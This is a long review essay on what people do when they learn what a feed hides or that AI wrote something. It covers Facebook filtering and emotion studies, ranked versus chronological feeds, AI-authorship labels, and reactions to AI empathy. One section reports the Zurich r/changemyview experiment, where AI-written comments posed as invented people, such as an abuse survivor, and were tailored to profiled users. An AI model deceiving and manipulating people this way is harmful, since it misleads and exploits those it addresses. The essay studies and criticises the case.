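Users of a ranked feed never see the posts it leaves out, whereas a reader who wonders whether AI wrote a story can at least read the story. When researchers showed a group of Facebook users the posts they had been missing, many were angry at first, but about half came to appreciate the filter by the end of the session. Months later, nearly all of those who replied to a follow-up were still on Facebook, though most had changed how they used it.

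### Forty people see what Facebook left out

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015) carried out the founding study, *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*. They recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, roughly matching the US population on gender, age, race and income. They first tested whether each person knew that Facebook filtered the feed, for instance by asking whether a public post by an imaginary friend called Sarah would appear there. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) thought their feed showed everything their friends posted. When they missed a post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or hadn't logged in often enough.

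Most of the other 15 had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven reasoned that with so many posts Facebook had to leave some out. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filtering, because Facebook showed them how many people each of their posts reached. Longtime users were not noticeably more likely to know, so people could use Facebook for years without learning that it filtered their feed.

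Participants then opened FeedVis, a program the researchers had built. It showed two columns, one with everything their friends had posted over a week or less and the other with only the posts that Facebook had put in their feed. A second screen sorted friends by how often their posts appeared in the participant's feed.

Fifteen of the 25 participants who hadn't known that Facebook filtered their posts were very surprised by how long the unfiltered list was. One compared the experience to "waking up in 'the Matrix'", the film about people who live in a simulation without knowing it. Nineteen of all 40 participants, including some who had known about the filter, were dissatisfied or angry. They were most upset when Facebook had hidden posts from close friends and family. One participant found a post by a friend who needed support and said they would have replied. Nine thought Facebook shouldn't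 choose posts for them at all.

Eleven people learned they had been wrong about their friends. Seven had assumed certain friends never posted, and a few that a friend had left Facebook. Others thought a friend was deliberately hiding posts from them. One said, "I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to that person."

Some of these users believed that friends had dropped them when the friends were posting as usual. The deceived businessman made the opposite mistake, believing that people loved him when they didn't. Learning the truth helped the users because they could get back in touch, and for some it was also good news. So their interest in the truth doesn't show whether they valued it for its own sake.

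### Why the anger subsided

Twenty-one of the 40 participants came to appreciate Facebook's filter during the session, which lasted between one and three hours. Many of the hidden posts turned out to be birthday wishes and "likes" that friends had exchanged with other people. When participants sorted 20 posts, half of them shown and half hidden, they moved only 17% to the other group, or three or four posts each, so most of the hidden posts stayed hidden. They had stronger views about whom they wanted to hear from, and moved 43% of their friends when sorting them by how often each should appear.

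Much of the anger therefore seems to have come from worry about missed posts. A woman who fears that she missed her sister's news will calm down if she learns it was only a stranger's birthday wishes. FeedVis could settle that worry because it showed the omitted posts. A notice saying only that software ranks the feed would have raised the worry without settling it. Some participants may also have become less angry simply because they got used to the idea, and the study had no control group to rule this out.

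The researchers emailed all 40 participants two to six months later. Of the 30 who replied, 24 said that taking part had raised their satisfaction with the feed or left it unchanged, and six said that it had lowered it. These answers are a rough measure of reflective preferences, meaning what people want once they have learned the facts and thought them over. The measure is rough because the ten who didn't reply may also have become less satisfied. If all ten did, the total would be 16 of 40.

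Behaviour changed more than satisfaction. Twenty-one of the 30 had started trying to influence what they saw. Thirteen were using the feed's settings for the first time, and most of them now deliberately sorted posts by date. Ten had changed how they dealt with friends, for instance by "liking" a post to keep its author in the feed or visiting a friend's page. One person felt less snubbed when nobody responded to their post, knowing that many friends had probably never seen it.

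Three people used Facebook less, and one of them had stopped altogether. "I felt like I was being lied to," this participant wrote, complaining that Facebook didn't show everything and didn't admit it. Better posts wouldn't have resolved this complaint, because it was about the concealment itself. Most of the others used what they had learned to get more out of the feed.

### Users' theories of the feed

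Facebook didn't say precisely how its filter worked, so users who knew about it came up with their own explanations. A 2016 follow-up, *First I “like” it, then I hide it*, describes ten such "folk theories", all listed in Quartz's *Facebook's news feed algorithm is so mysterious*. Some people thought they saw more of the friends they interacted with, and others thought that popular posts were shown to more people or that Facebook picked posts at random. Those who held the "Eye of Providence" theory thought Facebook could perceive things such as their political leanings, in ways they could never understand. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory*, found similar theories about both Facebook and Twitter in much larger samples, one of 3,375 people.

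A false theory can still be useful. Quartz describes a 1986 study of home thermostats in which some people wrongly thought that a thermostat works like a tap, so that turning it further makes more heat flow. In some cases they used less energy than people whose theory was closer to the truth. If knowledge is only valuable as a means, the tap theory is good enough for them. But false theories can also mislead people. Eslami and colleagues cite research on users who blocked new mothers because they thought the mothers posted too many baby pictures. The pictures filled their feeds because other people had made them popular.

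Most of the ten theories didn't suggest any way for people to change their feeds. When the researchers asked participants to try, they drew on only two of the theories, by interacting more with a friend or adjusting the settings. Eight of the 40 participants couldn't think of a way to do it. "If they told me what to do, I would do it!" said one woman, who wanted to see her cousin's posts.

Learning more about the software doesn't always alarm people. Büchi, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2021), in *Making sense of algorithmic profiling*, asked 292 American Facebook users to look up the interests and categories that Facebook had inferred about them for advertising. Some were shocked, but many others were underwhelmed because they had expected Facebook to know everything and found crude or mistaken guesses. Accurate guesses worried people more than wrong ones.

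### The Facebook emotion experiment

In January 2012, Facebook changed the emotional tone of some users' feeds for a week without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results of the experiment, which included 689,003 people. Software randomly left out some of their friends' posts containing positive words for one group, and some containing negative words for another. The posts stayed visible on the friends' own pages. People who saw fewer positive posts then used roughly one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly fewer negative words.

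The Facebook study's effects were tiny, but its publication caused an uproar. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, cite a poll of Guardian readers in which 84% said they had lost trust in Facebook and 66% said they were considering closing their accounts. People who answer a newspaper's poll about a scandal aren't typical users, and considering closing an account doesn't commit them to doing it. The journal's editor, Inder Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out, although as a private company it did not have to follow the journal's rules.

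Hallinan and colleagues read 2,790 comments on 20 news articles about the Facebook emotional contagion study. Some commenters objected to any experiment on users and compared themselves to lab rats. Others objected to the manipulation of the feed, and some of them seem not to have known until then that Facebook selected posts at all. A third group already despised Facebook and blamed its users for expecting better. Others saw nothing wrong, arguing that companies test their products all the time.

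People also kept asking, in the comments and in emails to one of the researchers, whether Facebook had included them in the experiment, and they had no way to find out. The week-long experiment had ended more than two years earlier, and nothing they decided could change it. This is some of the best evidence from research on feeds that people want to know even when the knowledge has little use. It isn't conclusive, because some might have wanted grounds for a complaint or an explanation for a gloomy week that January.

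### Being filtered and being experimented on

In early July 2014, while Facebook's experiment was in the news, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo asked 3,539 online workers about a short description of it (*Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern*, 2014). Of those who had already heard of the experiment, 46% said that Facebook shouldn't be allowed to go ahead with it, compared with 24% of those who hadn't. News coverage may have swayed the first group, or they may have learned details from it that the description left out, such as the lack of consent.

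The researchers also varied the description. Among people who hadn't heard of the real study, the answers depended on what Facebook would do to the feed:

| What Facebook would do | Shouldn't be allowed | Wouldn't want someone they cared about included |
|---|---|---|
| Hide positive posts from some users, negative posts from others | 24% | 35% |
| Hide only positive posts | 31% | 39% |
| Hide only negative posts | 26% | 31% |
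| Add positive posts for some users, negative posts for others | 17% | 26% |
| Add only positive posts | 14% | 20% |

Each version had only about 200 respondents, and after correction for multiple comparisons, only the last row differed reliably from the first. Still, people seem to mind losing their friends' posts more than receiving extra ones. An ordinary ranked feed also routinely hides posts, but the respondents were judging a departure from Facebook's usual selection, so someone who objected to the experiment may not have minded the usual filtering.

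Psychologists disagree about whether people dislike experiments in themselves. MindBlog's *Policy evaluation by randomized trials may provoke greater objections than implementing them* (2019) summarises 16 studies by Meyer and colleagues, with 5,873 participants. People often approved of giving everyone policy A, or everyone policy B, but disapproved of assigning A and B at random to see which worked better. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that people dislike an experiment no more than the worst treatment it gives anyone. After they corrected a statistical problem in the earlier work, the aversion disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested.

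The table fits their account of the Facebook case better. Every row describes an experiment, yet objections fell by about two-fifths from the first row to the last, in which nobody would lose a post or see a gloomier feed. Dislike of experiments may explain some of the remaining 14%. *Untangling research and practice* offers a broader explanation, that the public was growing uneasy about "big data" and was angry about Facebook's everyday practices as well as the study. If so, the outcry was partly about the filter, but it doesn't measure how much people would have minded the filter alone.

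### What people do when the ranking changes

Posting an angry comment takes little effort, so it helps to see what people do when the ranking is removed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election in which consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw the newest posts first. They spent substantially less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook.

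Less time on a platform could mean that people enjoyed it less, or that the ranking had kept them scrolling longer than they wanted. A newer experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that its users weren't strongly attached to ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, 79% of those moved to the chronological feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 81% of those who kept the ranked feed. That difference could be due to chance, and the move had no significant effect on their life satisfaction.

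Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one had a larger effect than the reverse. Of those who were switched, 82% kept up their use of X, against 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The people who were switched also became more conservative in their opinions on current politics. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one and 58% fewer posts from news organisations.

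Users who moved to the ranked feed also began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in their chronological feeds too, so someone who tries the ranked feed and later leaves it doesn't get her old feed back. Users therefore have a practical reason to know about ranking early, which they could easily miss if they judged a feed only by whether they enjoyed it.

The researchers told participants which feed to use, so the study can't show whether participants would have noticed the change unprompted. Participants also didn't have a free choice about switching back, because the researchers paid them to stay on the assigned feed and sent two reminders. Even so, about 11% of those whose settings the researchers could check were not on that feed. People who had to change feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% against 20.9%), but the difference could be due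 to chance.

Researchers have also tried replacing the platforms' ranking with their own. Gauthier and colleagues mention a study that used a browser extension to move hostile partisan and anti-democratic posts up or down in X's ranked feed, which changed how users felt about the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five new rankings, four designed to reduce polarization and one to increase knowledge of the news, on 9,386 social media users who had agreed to take part. The paper's subtitle refers to reducing polarization "without sacrificing engagement". If people use a feed just as much after someone reranks it for a different purpose, their earlier use was not evidence that they preferred the platform's own ranking.

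### Why most people stay with the ranked feed

Before the experiment on X began, 76% of participants used the default ranked feed and 24% had switched to the chronological one. Those who had switched were somewhat older and better educated, used X more often, and were more likely to use it for serious news. All participants were active users who had joined a survey panel, so the shares among all X users may differ.

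One reading is that most people don't mind. Three-quarters of these users didn't switch to the chronological feed, though it was only a tab away. The ranked feed also had more entertainment. Half of Eslami's participants came to appreciate Facebook's filter after seeing exactly what it hid, so many people who stay with a ranked feed would probably stay even if fully informed.

But people can't reject a filter they don't know exists, and 25 of Eslami's 40 participants had never heard of it. Others don't know how to change it or find it too much trouble. Some of Eslami's participants were frustrated that Facebook kept moving the setting for sorting posts by date. The pages that Büchi and colleagues asked people to visit were at least seven steps from Facebook's home screen. Only 21% of participants had ever seen the list of their interests, and only 13% had seen the list of their categories.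 Those pages concern advertising, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 24% on X, but they suggest how much a few extra steps can matter. Büchi and colleagues also describe research on "digital resignation" and on Norwegians who found algorithms irritating but unavoidable. People who feel this way may leave a setting alone even though they dislike what it does.

A user can dislike what the ranking promotes and still prefer it to a chronological feed, particularly if that feed buries her friends' updates under hourly posts from news pages. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026), Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified divisive content that users said they didn't want. Those users might have welcomed a ranking that followed their stated preferences, but they could only choose between the existing ranking and a chronological feed.

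The same difficulties apply in Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each feed that isn't based on profiling (using personal data to predict what a user will like). Low take-up of this option would be better evidence of indifference if users knew about it, could find it easily and didn't have to choose it again on each visit. A trial that gave some new users the unprofiled feed by default and others the profiled one would provide better evidence. If most people in both groups kept the feed they started with, habit and effort would explain much of the low take-up.

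Even then, the figures would measure only which feed people want. Ruth might read her platform's explanation of how it ranks posts, decide that the ranking suits her, and visit her brother's page now and then to check for posts it has hidden. The opt-out figures would not distinguish her from people who don't know that anything is missing.

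## How judgments of a work change when people learn that AI made it

Someone who learns that AI wrote the story she has just read will probably rate it lower, even though the words are the same. Researchers have found such drops in ratings for news, fiction and paintings. Most are small, and the cause is disputed.

The reason people judge a work differently after learning that AI made it matters for whether they value knowing. A reader who marks an article down because she expects mistakes is using the label as a clue to its accuracy, while a reader who marks a poem down because nobody felt what it describes cares about the author.

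### Four explanations

A reader who learns that AI made a work may infer that it is of lower quality. She may miss having a human author who meant the words and took trouble over them. She may resent that somebody hid AI's role from her. Or she may dislike AI in general, and so think less of anything labeled as AI-made. All four explanations could be true at once, but they predict different results.

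| Explanation | A result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Readers expect lower quality | The drop shrinks when readers learn that a person checked the work |
| Readers miss a human mind | The drop is largest for meaning and authenticity, and remains even when the work is plainly good |
| Readers object to concealment | The drop is larger when AI's role comes out later than when a label states it at the start |
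| Readers dislike AI in general | The drop is similar for every kind of work, and largest among people with the lowest opinion of AI |

Most label experiments can't test the third explanation. Participants see the label before or alongside the work, so as far as they know, nobody has hidden anything from them.

### News and accuracy

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested an AI label on 3,861 British adults. The participants came from a panel recruited by random sampling from postal addresses, which represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most such studies. In mid-2024, they read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with a line stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale and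 interest in learning more about the policy by 0.10 on a four-point scale. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on concern about misinformation in online news.

Support for a policy rests on firmer convictions than a judgment of one article, so its stability is weak evidence about why the accuracy ratings fell. Half of the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in newsrooms, and their ratings are more informative. The label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points among them and 0.24 among everyone else. The researchers had expected the opposite. A neutral explanation shouldn't soften a dislike of AI on principle, but it might reassure readers who took the label as a warning that something was wrong. However, the explanation changed the label's effect on only this one of four outcomes, so the finding may be due to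 chance.

Altay and Gilardi reported in 2024 that people thought headlines less accurate and were less willing to share them when they were labelled "AI-generated", whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. According to Prajod and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi attributed this to readers assuming that AI had done everything without human supervision. If they are right, telling readers about the humans involved should help, as *More Human or More AI?* (2026) recommends.

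The small news study by Prajod and colleagues offers little evidence that telling readers about human review helps. Trust fell when detailed notices said that a journalist or editor had reviewed the article, and stayed about the same with one-line notices that did not mention review. But the detailed notices were also much longer and gave an address for reporting errors, which may have made readers think about errors. A better test would compare two notices that differ only in the sentence about the editor.

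Readers may also draw the wrong conclusions from a label. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes research by Höltervennhoff and colleagues on claims illustrated with pictures. Labels on AI images made people doubt both false and true claims, and false claims next to human-made pictures became more believable. According to *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), the same research found that users would prefer platforms to label all AI content. People who want labels to help them avoid errors may therefore avoid some but make others.

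### Stories and poems

Accuracy matters less in fiction, but the penalty exists there too. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. They kept the writing the same and changed only what they told readers about its author. Attributing the writing to AI lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

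The researchers then tried to "break" the penalty, as Raj put it (Dolan, 2026, *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*). They switched from first person to third, replaced human characters with animals, aliens and robots, gave the AI a name and a gender, and had people read about AI's emotional abilities beforehand. None of these changes reliably removed the penalty.

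In the last experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning short stories by human writers. Ratings fell by 0.39 points when the researchers attributed the stories to AI. They fell by the same amount when the stories were attributed to a person using AI, although Altay and Gilardi's account of news might suggest that human involvement would reduce the drop. Expectations of poor quality don't easily explain these results, since the stories were good and readers could read the full text. Other evidence suggests that it matters how much AI contributes. In *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024), ratings of essays and stories fell especially when AI had supplied new content.

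Raj and colleagues think readers rate supposedly AI-written text lower because it seems less authentic. Readers found such text less authentic whenever the researchers measured this, and the penalty was no longer detectable after adjusting for authenticity. This fits the idea that readers miss having a human mind behind the text. But people rated authenticity after learning about the author, so someone who simply dislikes AI could have given lower ratings for both authenticity and enjoyment.

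The penalty is also small enough for a study to miss. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023) concluded in an early paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, that disclosure had no meaningful effect. In one of the later experiments, 864 participants could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample, and the label made no detectable difference to how many did. Abel and Johnson found much the same when they sold the ending of a story. Readers may sincerely like a text less when they think AI wrote it, but not by enough to change whether they give up ten cents to read more.

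### Paintings at a glance and on reflection

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, found that an AI label lowered students' liking of paintings more when they reflected on the work than when they judged it quickly. AI made all the paintings, and the researchers used only those that people couldn't reliably tell from human work. One group of the 126 students saw each painting for half a second while holding a four-digit number in memory, then gave a first impression. The other group looked for at least five seconds and thought about what the painting meant. The label lowered liking by 0.11 on a seven-point scale in the hurried group and by 0.45 in the reflective group. If a general dislike of AI explained the penalty, it should have appeared almost as soon as people saw the label.

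This favours the view that people miss a human mind, because they seem to mark a painting down mainly when they look for a meaning in it. However, the researchers had told the reflective group to consider the "intended creative meaning", which draws attention to what an AI painting may lack. Gallery visitors might react more like the hurried group. In another experiment, with 127 people, a description of about thirty words, the same under both labels, narrowed the gap. The description suggested what a painting might evoke without mentioning anyone who had intended it, so some viewers may care more about finding a meaning than about whether somebody intended it.

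*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) pooled earlier experiments and found that the AI label moderately lowered judgments of a work's meaning, but only slightly lowered feelings such as liking and the perception of features such as colour, as the missing-mind explanation predicts. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* describes an experiment in which the label reduced awe only among people who strongly believed that creativity belongs to humans.

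De Rooij also found that older people penalised AI art more than younger people did, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep*. Pew's survey suggested the reverse, since adults under 30 were the most likely to say they would like a painting less if they learned that AI made it. The experiments are older than the survey, so attitudes may have changed, and they sampled different populations. But if the people who object most to AI art in surveys don't penalise it most in experiments, general dislike can't be the main reason for the penalty. Mentioning AI doesn't always put people off either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a plain notice that a chatbot was AI changed none of the perceptions the researchers measured, perhaps because users already knew.

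### Crediting a favourite picture to a person

Outside experiments, people often see no label and have to guess. *Beauty Is Human*, an October 2026 paper by Chen, Zhu and Zheng, uses data from an online quiz in which readers of a blog judged whether people or AI had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-made. The analysis covers 9,152 people who also named a favourite and had judged who made it. They credited their own favourite to a human 76.6% of the time, while others credited the same pictures to a human 54.6% of the time. The gap was 22.1 percentage points after adjusting for how human each picture looked to everyone and how readily each person answered "human". It was almost the same for AI-made and human-made favourites, so people weren't just recognising human work.

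People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may conclude that a person made it because they find it so moving. The respondents named their favourites after judging all the pictures, so they could also have chosen from those they had already credited to humans.

The researchers therefore reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated ten poems and guessed the author of each one only after rating it. People still rated poems they believed to be human-written 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale than poems they believed to be AI-written, close to the 0.81-point difference that explicit labels made in other groups. But readers can start to suspect AI authorship while reading a poem, so asking about authorship last doesn't settle the matter.

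The quiz also shows that a general dislike of AI art has little effect on which works people prefer when there are no labels. Of the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made work as their favourite, compared with 60% of those with the highest opinion. Four in five of that 47% believed that a person had made their favourite.

For people who care about human authorship, accurate labels would have brought far more bad news than good. About 38% of all respondents had a favourite picture that they thought was human work but was made by AI. The paper's figures imply that only about 6% made the opposite mistake about their favourite. The quiz's organiser had chosen AI pictures without obvious defects, which may have widened this gap.

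We can't tell from the data whether the respondents wanted to know who made the pictures, because nobody offered to keep the answers from them or charged them for finding out. They had volunteered for a quiz on that subject, so they were probably more curious than most people, but perhaps mainly about their own skill. The researchers also had no ratings from after the answers came out, so they couldn't tell whether people who learned the truth stopped loving a picture or changed their minds about AI art.

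### What the brain does with a label on a face

Ratings depend on what people are willing to report. Mitrevska and colleagues looked for signs of a label's influence that appear before people give a rating. In their October 2026 paper, 30 people viewed real and AI-generated faces with no label, a "Made with AI" label or a "Made by a human" label, and some of the labels were false. The researchers recorded eye movements and measured brain activity with electrodes on the scalp.

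The researchers examined three brain signals. The first peaks within about a third of a second and is associated with surprise at a mismatch. It was stronger for labelled faces than for unlabelled ones, whether or not the label was true. The second, associated with reconsidering what one sees, was stronger for falsely labelled faces than for unlabelled ones. The third, a slower signal of emotional engagement, did not change with labelling. None of the three signals differed between AI-generated and real faces. People also looked at labelled faces in more and shorter glances.

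The first result may have occurred only because there was something extra on the screen. The second is more interesting, because viewers can detect that a label is false only if they have some idea of the truth. The researchers conclude that the faces themselves gave no reliable cue to their origin. However, they had used a preliminary study with 169 raters to try to select AI faces that people consistently recognised as synthetic. If viewers could still recognise these faces as synthetic, that would explain how they noticed the false labels.

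People can also notice a contradiction without minding it. The emotional signal didn't change, so there is no sign that viewers minded, though 30 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Beliefs about a face can change how people feel about it. In earlier work by Eiserbeck and colleagues, which the paper cites, viewers who believed a smile was AI-generated had a much weaker emotional response to it than usual, while angry faces affected them as before. But the 30 participants couldn't choose whether to see a label, so their reactions don't show whether they wanted to know a face's origin.

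### Admitting it and being found out

People also judge the person who used the AI. LeeYouk summarises 13 experiments in which Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. In a separate paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they argue that using AI departs from how people expect others to work, and so seems less committed and less authentic. A student whose professor grades essays with AI may accept that her grade is fair and still feel that nobody bothered to read her essay.

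People who don't disclose their use of AI avoid this penalty until they are found out. Long tested this in *The Disclosure Dilemma* with 1,500 people and an AI-generated public health message. Readers who were told about AI's role at the start found the message less credible and retained 17% less of its information, but the institution kept its credibility. Readers did not suspect AI without a disclosure, but those who learned of it afterwards came to see the source as much less trustworthy and transparent.

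This is the best experimental support for the concealment explanation, because only the timing of the disclosure differed, not AI's role. An early label mostly hurt the message, while a late revelation mostly hurt the source. The first penalty could come from doubts about quality or from missing a human author, but the second looks more like a response to having been misled. A health agency that cares only about this week's message therefore has a reason to stay silent about AI's role, but doing so risks the public trust it may need next year.

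### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In a case outside the laboratory, members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview learned only afterwards that AI had written some of the comments posted there. People use the forum to post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it, and they publicly award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Over about four months between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted 1,783 AI-written comments from accounts that looked like those of ordinary members. They told neither the members nor the moderators, although the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments.

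Some comments included invented life stories, with accounts posing as people such as a male victim of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, another AI system first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, to tailor the argument to them. The researchers read each comment before posting it to check that it wasn't harmful. But they told the AI that the users had given informed consent, which was false.

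The researchers reported that no member had said they suspected AI was writing the comments. But the forum's rules tell members not to accuse one another of using AI, so people with doubts may have kept quiet. Still, the accounts collected more than 100 deltas, so many members took them seriously.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it ended. The moderators announced it to the forum on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. Many members were furious, and Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but maintained that the dangers of AI persuasion made the study necessary.

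Members had at least four reasons to be angry, and a "written by AI" label on each comment would have addressed some of them better than others.

| Complaint | What would have removed it | Would an AI label have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote the comments | Having people write them | Largely, since members could have ignored them |
| The identities were false | Arguing without invented life stories | Mostly, since readers would have known that no victim or counsellor was speaking |
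| Nobody had consented | Recruiting volunteers beforehand | No, since members would still have been in an experiment they hadn't joined |
| The comments manipulated people | Giving everyone the same honest arguments | Only partly, since the label wouldn't have revealed the profiling |

The moderators stressed consent. They cited OpenAI's research as a better example because it had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on members, so they can hardly have objected to all AI research on persuasion. The earlier anger over Facebook's emotion experiment, in which no AI system posed as a person, also suggests that secret experiments and manipulation can anger people even when the other two complaints don't apply.

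The false identities bear most directly on the question of contact with reality. An argument about tax policy is equally sound whoever wrote it, but an account of surviving abuse gives the reader a reason to change her mind only if the abuse happened. A member who replied to the supposed survivor by describing her own abuse could also complain that the understanding person she thought she was confiding in did not exist. She could have made the same complaint if a human research assistant had invented the survivor.

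No comparison group met human commenters with false identities, or honest AI commenters, so there is no way to tell how much of the anger came from each of the four complaints. The loudest members may not have represented the rest. Members also saw the announcement whether they wanted to or not, so their anger shows that they minded the deception, but not that they would have chosen to learn of it. The moderators published the names of the accounts. The number of members who searched that list for someone they had replied to would be better evidence of a wish to know than the number who posted angry comments.

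## How people respond to knowing that a companion or comforter is an AI

Tom, the widower with the AI companion, talks to it every evening even though he knows that no person reads what he types. His comfort may come from the words alone. But comfort can also come from believing that somebody chose the words out of concern, and an AI that is honest about what it is will fall short there, however well it writes. Experiments suggest that both the words and this belief matter. Telling people that AI wrote a kind message usually reduces its effect but rarely eliminates it. Some people would rather confide in a machine because it isn't a person.

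### The same comfort under a different label

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked people to describe a complicated situation in their lives and sent each a reply. The experiment independently varied whether AI or another person wrote the reply and which of the two it was labeled as coming from. AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI, and some reported unease.

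These two effects were about the same size, according to USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) notes that they cancelled out when labels were truthful, and people felt equally heard by AI and by a person. A service can't combine AI's wording with the appeal of a human author without lying about who wrote the message.

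The human writers in that experiment had no training in giving support. Ovsyannikova and colleagues therefore compared AI with people chosen for their compassionate writing, and then with crisis line volunteers. Their 556 participants rated AI's replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which replies came from AI. However, they were judging replies to other people's troubles, and someone who admires such a reply can still feel let down on learning that AI wrote the one she received herself.

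*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote replies to participants' own emotional experiences, and the researchers attributed the replies to either AI or a human. Participants found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Those who suspected that a supposedly human reply had been written with AI's help also gave lower ratings, although an oddly worded reply could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating.

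Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that when a reply mainly expressed an understanding of the person's feelings, people rated it almost the same whether it was labeled as human or AI. When a reply expressed shared feeling or concern, they rated it lower if it was labeled as AI. A general dislike of AI should have lowered ratings for all of these replies. The pattern makes more sense if people accept that a machine can work out that they are grieving, but not that it grieves with them or wants to help.

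A student replication supports the main result. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a newer AI model and analysed answers from 272 people. They rated the replies' empathy at 9.2 out of 10 when they thought a person had written them and 8.5 when they thought AI had. The gap was 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 in the original, and was clearest for shared feeling and concern. But 8.5 is still a high score, so people perceived most of the empathy even when they thought the replies came from AI.

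Not every experiment finds a penalty. In Festor and colleagues' experiment on relationship advice, AI advice scored higher on overall quality, understanding and apparent wish to help, whether it was labelled as AI or human, but the researchers don't list shared feeling among its advantages. The value of advice may depend less on its source than the value of sympathy does, because a good suggestion about how to apologise to a brother works just as well no matter who thought of it.

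### Waiting for a person

Ratings measure how a label affects people who have already received a reply. Rubin and colleagues also let participants choose between an immediate reply from AI and a later one from a person. According to the magazine Nautilus, 40% were willing to wait up to two years for the person. Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* mentions only "days or weeks". Nautilus describes the other 60% as preferring an immediate reply from a chatbot, so the 40% probably includes people who were willing to wait only a much shorter time than two years.

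People who agree to a short wait give something up, but agreeing to the longest waits is harder to take literally. A woman upset about a quarrel today is unlikely to need comforting about it in two years. If she accepts such a wait, she may be expressing how strongly she prefers people, or she may want something from the reader besides relief.

Some participants wanted another person to know what had happened to them. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that they chose to wait just so that a person would read their account, even though no reply would follow. The quality of a reply can't explain this choice, because they wouldn't receive one.

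Most people who waited for a human reply gave more ordinary reasons. They expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Their expectations of feeling better understood and less lonely are predictions about the effects of a reply, so they could be wrong. Those who chose AI mainly wanted a quick answer or were curious.

### Choosing between two decks

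*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) compared whose empathy people choose with how they rate the empathy they receive. In the first study, participants read 20 short descriptions of painful events and imagined each one happening to them. In one, you visit your father to tell him at last how much you care about him, and find that he has died in his sleep. After each description, participants picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read a sympathetic message that really came from that source, and rated it.

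The second study repeated this with students, and the third used better human writers. In the fourth, participants described six of their own experiences and chose a source for the reply to each. About eight hours later, the researchers began sending replies to two of the six, one from each source if the participant had chosen both.

| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Times people chose the human | AI's lead in ratings (points) |
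|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 online adults | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 students | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 students | People selected for empathy, and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 online adults | Paid online writers | 58.4% | 0.26 |

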